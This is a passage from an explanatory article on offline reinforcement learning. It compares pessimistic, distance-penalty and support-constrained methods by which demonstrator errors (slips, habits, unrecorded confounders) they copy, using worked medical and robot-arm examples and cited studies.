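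The pessimistic learner would stay with the good arm only if L were above about 2.8. That threshold grows with the square root of the dataset size, so more data weakens the protection against a false reward. Someone who deferred to the expert would take the 99-to-1 split as evidence about which arm is better, however many records there were. The LCB rule uses the counts only to estimate how precise the averages are.

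### When the data are biased the wrong way

The constraint that protects a learner from a bad reward can also make a good one ineffective. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward would fail to produce the right behavior if the dataset's bias conflicted with what the user wants. They are particularly concerned about social biases, such as racial or gender bias, which a designer can't easily correct by relabeling the data with different rewards.

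If a hospital's doctors never gave one group of patients a drug that would have helped them, raising the reward for survival won't lead a sufficiently pessimistic learner to prescribe it, because no record shows such a patient receiving the drug and surviving.

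## Evidence on which of the demonstrator's mistakes are copied

When doctors wrongly withhold a treatment from everyone, their records contain nothing a learner could use to correct the error. Other errors do appear in the data. A doctor who usually gives the right treatment may occasionally make a mistake. Doctors on a ward may make the same error nearly every time, so their records contain few examples of better decisions. A doctor may also act on information that nobody recorded, which can make a sound decision look like an error or an error look like a success.

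Whether an offline learner copies these mistakes depends partly on its penalty. The LCB rule's penalty shrinks as records accumulate, but the distance penalties in methods such as TD3+BC and CQL don't shrink unless someone changes the setting.

### Occasional slips

Suppose doctors gave the right treatment, which always succeeds, in 90 recorded cases and the wrong one, which always fails, in ten. A clone that matches the doctors' frequencies gives the wrong treatment one time in ten. The LCB rule with L = 1.36 scores the right treatment 0.86 and the wrong one −0.43, so it chooses the right one. It would do so at any other L too, since the counts and the outcomes favor the same treatment. Unlike other count-based methods, SPIBB can repeat such a mistake, because it keeps a rarely recorded action at the demonstrator's probability.

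Buckman and colleagues tested slips in a small gridworld, where the demonstrator acted optimally half the time and at random otherwise. As they increased the dataset from one transition to 200,000, a learner that penalized uncertainty approached the best policy, while one that penalized distance from the demonstrator improved on imitation but stopped short of the best policy. They also show that a distance penalty is a crude uncertainty penalty, which is set as if every action were as uncertain as possible, however often that action appears in the data.

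### How a distance penalty reweights the demonstrator's habits

Many methods look for the policy with the highest average value minus τ times its KL divergence from the behavior policy. Mei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement*, give the solution:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one, and a small τ means a weak pull toward the demonstrator. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with λ in place of 1/τ. The formula doesn't include the number of records.

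A demonstrator might take the worse of two actions 90 percent of the time, when the better one is worth 1 more. At τ = 1, the better action has a weight of 0.1 × e, or 0.27, against 0.9 for the worse one, so the learner takes the better action 23 percent of the time. At τ = 0.2, the factor e becomes e⁵, about 148, and the learner takes the better action 94 percent of the time. The LCB rule takes the better action every time once the data covers both actions well.

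The next table adds a case where the better action is worth only 0.1 more. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and recorded averages that equal the true means.

| Rule | Better action worth 1 more | Better action worth 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, τ = 1 | 23% | 11% |
| Distance penalty, τ = 0.2 | 94% | 15% |
| LCB, L = 1.36 | 100% from about 10 records | 100% from about 820 records |

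A learner with a distance penalty therefore corrects mistakes that lose a lot of reward much better than mistakes that lose little. This is also true of occasional slips. If the demonstrator takes the worse action 10 percent of the time, the learner at τ = 1 takes it 4 percent of the time when it lowers the reward by 1, but 9 percent of the time when it lowers the reward by 0.1.

### Habitual errors

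Both penalties do worse when the demonstrator's habit is stronger. If the demonstrator takes the worse action 999 times in 1,000 and the better action is worth 0.1 more, the LCB rule copies the error until it has about 173,000 records, because only one record in a thousand contains the better action.

Under the distance penalty, no amount of data makes the learner prefer the better action unless someone lowers τ. With a difference of 1 in value, τ must be below 0.46 for the 90–10 demonstrator and below 0.14 for the 999–1 demonstrator. A designer can lower τ that far, but the weaker penalty also makes the learner more likely to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Dong and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which a tight constraint passes on the demonstrator's flaws and a loose one brings back errors about unfamiliar actions.

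One alternative is to restrict the learner to the demonstrator's support without requiring it to match the demonstrator's frequencies. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a method that divides the behavior policy's probabilities out of the formula, so the weight of each action in the support depends only on its estimated value. In the example with a difference of 1, the better action's share becomes 73 percent at τ = 1 and 99 percent at τ = 0.2, whether the demonstrator chose it one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

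*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the appeal of this approach. When a method constrains action probabilities, the learned policy depends on the demonstrator's overall quality and can remain far from optimal even if the data contain the best behavior. But how often an action appears in the data also indicates how reliable its value estimate is. Under the support rule, an estimate based on one lucky record counts as much as one based on a thousand records, unless the method also accounts for uncertainty.

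### Stopping between the recorded action and the best one

When actions are continuous, such as a drug dose or the force on a robot's joint, a learner can compromise between copying and improving. TD3+BC does this by maximizing the average over the records of

λQ(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

The second term is the copying penalty, in which a is the recorded action. A larger λ makes it matter less.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the recorded action isn't the best one and λ is finite, TD3+BC converges to a policy strictly worse than the best policy. Because Q peaks at the best action, a tiny step from there toward the recorded action barely lowers Q but noticeably reduces the copying penalty. Moving off the best action therefore improves the training objective, even if the learner's value estimates are exact.

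The theorem's condition is too broad when a state has many records, because the squared penalty then pulls the learned policy toward the average of the recorded actions. Errors scattered evenly around the best action cancel out in that average, but a consistent bias, such as always giving too high a dose, does not.

The paper's toy problem has such a bias. Each action is a point in the plane, and its value is minus its squared distance from the optimum at (0,0). The 10,000 recorded actions are scattered around (2,2) with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. The researchers tried three forms of the copying term, based on squared distance, KL divergence and weighted likelihood. With all three, the learned policy stopped between the data's center and the optimum, with weighted likelihood coming closest to the optimum.

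For the squared form with exact values, the stopping point is (2,2)/(1 + λ), which is (1,1) when λ = 1 and (0.1,0.1) when λ = 19. The data included good actions, since about 27 of the 10,000 records should lie within 0.5 of the optimum, but the copying term gives each of those records the same weight as any other.

The proposed remedy, proximal action replacement, begins halfway through training to replace some of the recorded actions the learner copies with the learner's own proposals. It does this when the proposals are better aligned with the direction in which estimated value increases, and it gives less weight to proposals with unusual estimated values. On nine simulated walking datasets, this raised TD3+BC's average score from 75.3 to 87.7.

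Deleting misaligned recorded actions without replacing them gave a score of 78.7. Replacing them without the reduced weights gave 74.3, which was below the original method, and did the most harm on data that included expert behavior. Across the four methods tested, replacement helped most on data from many stages of training and least on data that included an expert. Asadulaev and colleagues had likewise found that weaker copying helps mainly on poor data. The researchers set the strength of the safeguard by type of dataset, so they relied on some knowledge of how good the data were.

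### Data dominated by poor trajectories

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested how well offline methods find good behavior among bad. They trained CQL, implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC on mixtures of trajectories from random policies and from mediocre or expert ones. The mediocre or expert trajectories made up 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent of each mixture. When poor trajectories dominated, the standard methods did not do much better than the dataset's average return.

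Their remedy learns a weight for each recorded step. The weights favor high rewards, but the weighted steps must still be consistent with the behavior of a single policy. The offline method then trains on the weighted data. This weighting improved all three methods across 72 datasets, although the researchers have no theoretical guarantee for it.

A simpler approach samples more often from trajectories with high total reward. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing* (2022) notes that this leaves the support unchanged while giving the learner a better behavior policy to stay near. Hong and colleagues found that it works less well when trajectories start in different places. A poor driver who starts near the destination can earn a high return, so the learner may copy poor driving along with good driving. Both kinds of reweighting keep the learner close to a policy that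 no demonstrator followed, because the designer has used the rewards to decide which behavior to emphasize. If the rewards are wrong, the learner stays close to the wrong behavior.

The balance of good and bad behavior can also vary between states. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a highway in very different ways, some of them badly. A learner should stay close to what the drivers do at the light but be more selective about which drivers it imitates when merging.

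CQL has difficulty doing both. In the version that Singh and colleagues analyze, it lowers an action's value by

α (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

where α is the same in every state. In the 90–10 example with a difference of 1, the policy and the critic balance when the better action's probability is 0.1 + 0.09/α. This is 19 percent at α = 1 and reaches 100 percent only when α is 0.1 or less. A setting low enough to correct the bad habit in one state may be too low to keep the learner away from dangerous actions in another.

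Singh and colleagues tested CQL and advantage-weighted regression in a maze where the recorded behavior was consistent in narrow hallways and haphazard in wide rooms. Both methods copied the haphazard actions and got stuck in the rooms, even after the researchers had tuned them by running the policies in the maze. With weaker penalties, they hit the walls in the hallways. A modified CQL, which specifically lowers the values of poor actions that the demonstrator often takes, succeeded 80 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a method with a single penalty strength can safely improve on such data, even at the best setting.

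The data may also cover states unevenly. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* that CQL was ineffective when a few states supplied most of the records. They improved it by retrieving related past experiences.

Hong and colleagues point out that earlier support constraints had shown no significant advantage over constraints on frequencies. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because, in standard benchmark datasets, behavior varies about as much in one state as in another. The case for support constraints is therefore strongest where good and bad demonstrators agree in some situations and differ in others, as they probably do in a hospital.

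### Choices based on missing information

With enough records, the LCB rule corrects a slip or a habit, provided some of those records include the better action. More records don't help when the demonstrator knew something that the data omit.

Suppose half of a ward's patients are frail. Doctors can see who is frail, but nobody records it. The doctors give sturdy patients a strong treatment and frail patients a gentle one, which is the best choice for each group. The table shows the probability of recovery.

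| Treatment | Sturdy | Frail | Recorded average | Average if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Gentle | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The doctors make no mistakes, and their patients recover 65 percent of the time. The treatments have equal counts in the data, so the LCB rule penalizes them equally whatever the value of L. The strong treatment has a much better recorded average, so the rule gives it to everyone. This replaces half of the doctors' correct decisions with mistakes, and recovery falls to 55 percent.

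Cloning doesn't preserve the doctors' skill either. A clone that gives each treatment half the time, without knowing who is frail, gets 57.5 percent. A distance penalty with τ = 1 gets about 57 percent, slightly better than LCB, because it keeps some of the doctors' use of the gentle treatment. Its persistent pull toward the doctors' behavior, which also preserves bad habits, limits the damage here. Matching the doctors' 65 percent would require a record of frailty or someone who can see the patient.

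The problem can't be detected from the data, because the records would look exactly the same if all patients were alike, doctors chose at random, and the treatments worked 90 and 40 percent of the time. In that case, giving everyone the strong treatment would be right. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves a similar result for decisions with many steps, where different environments can produce identical data if the demonstrators adjusted to the difference. Its medical examples are unrecorded genetic conditions and socio-economic status. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) warns that standard offline methods become considerably biased when the demonstrator acted on information missing from the dataset. Collecting more records reduces sampling uncertainty but not this bias.

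This could have happened in the vasopressin study, whose data omitted antibiotics and control of the infection's source. Its records alone can't show how much of the learned rule's difference from clinicians' practice was an improvement and how much came from those omissions.

The recorded action is sometimes wrong. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) lists delayed charting, documentation mistakes and coding practices as reasons a treatment record may not match the treatment a patient received. A count-based penalty then gives the learner confidence in the wrong action. The paper uses the patient's next state as a clue to which treatment was actually given. For example, a sudden rise in blood pressure might suggest that a nurse gave a drug before anyone charted it.

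### Whether the learner inherits competence

If pessimism approaches imitation on expert data, a pessimistic learner trained on successful demonstrations should perform at least about as well as a clone. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* includes a test of this on a real robot arm, which had to insert a peg into a board with 1 to 2 millimeters of clearance.

Behavior cloning and a conservative learner, CalQL, trained on the same 50 successful human demonstrations. CalQL is a version of CQL that uses the value of a reference policy to keep its estimates from becoming too low. In 20 trials each, cloning succeeded 70 percent of the time. CalQL succeeded 10 percent of the time when it always took its preferred action and 20 percent when it sampled actions from its policy. When it sampled, it also made jerky movements that appear nowhere in the demonstrations and caused four safety violations.

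This was a small test of one conservative method, in a paper that proposes a different one. But the gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and the simulated tasks show a similar pattern. In a kitchen task with 19 successful demonstrations, cloning succeeded 69 percent of the time. After 300,000 steps of further practice, CalQL reached 23 percent and CQL 6 percent. The gap was smaller in a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Before any practice, cloning succeeded 90 percent of the time and both conservative methods about 70 percent.

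The paper's explanation is that small sets of successful demonstrations don't contain enough information to learn good value estimates. Behavior cloning only has to predict what the person did, while CalQL has to use those demonstrations to learn how much worse the untried alternatives are.

Mei and colleagues provide some support for this from the opposite direction. They trained robots on 200 expert demonstrations and 100 autonomous attempts per task, including failures. In five simulated tasks, a policy that cloned all the data succeeded 31.0 percent of the time, and an offline method with a separate value estimate succeeded 39.0 percent of the time. In a fruit-tree spraying task, the clone never succeeded, and the other method succeeded in 21 percent of trials. They also found that their own method became overconfident about bad actions if it gave failures less weight when learning to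 predict success.

### Why neural networks may not fall back on imitation

The theorems showing that pessimism leads to imitation rely on counts of relevant records, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. A neural network therefore has to determine which images and actions are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to another. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no one knew how to compute useful uncertainty estimates for neural networks, which left distance penalties as the only option with theoretical support. Later methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement among several networks rather than from counts.

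A network also shares its parameters across all states and actions, whereas a table of values stores each entry separately. When training lowers the network's value for an unrecorded action, it can therefore lower the values of similar recorded actions. Dong and colleagues warn that these penalties can spread to good actions within the data and cause actions to be ranked incorrectly. For a peg with a millimeter of clearance, misranking two similar movements could be enough to cause failure.

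Another weakness of a penalty for leaving the demonstrator's policy is that the learner usually has to estimate that policy with a network too. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examined networks that predict an expert's action as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. The variance collapsed toward zero far from the demonstrations, where it should have grown because the network had no evidence about what the expert would do.

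The KL penalty for moving the mean action by d contains the term d²/(2σ²), where σ² is the predicted variance. For d = 0.1, this term is 0.5 when σ is 0.1 and 50 when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore keeps the learner closest to the network's prediction of the expert's action in states the expert never visited, where the predicted variance is smallest and the prediction is often poor.

Rudner and colleagues studied agents that kept learning by acting, so their performance results don't directly measure the harm to a purely offline learner. When they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, the agents learned much better. The peg experiment didn't test which of these problems caused CalQL's failures.
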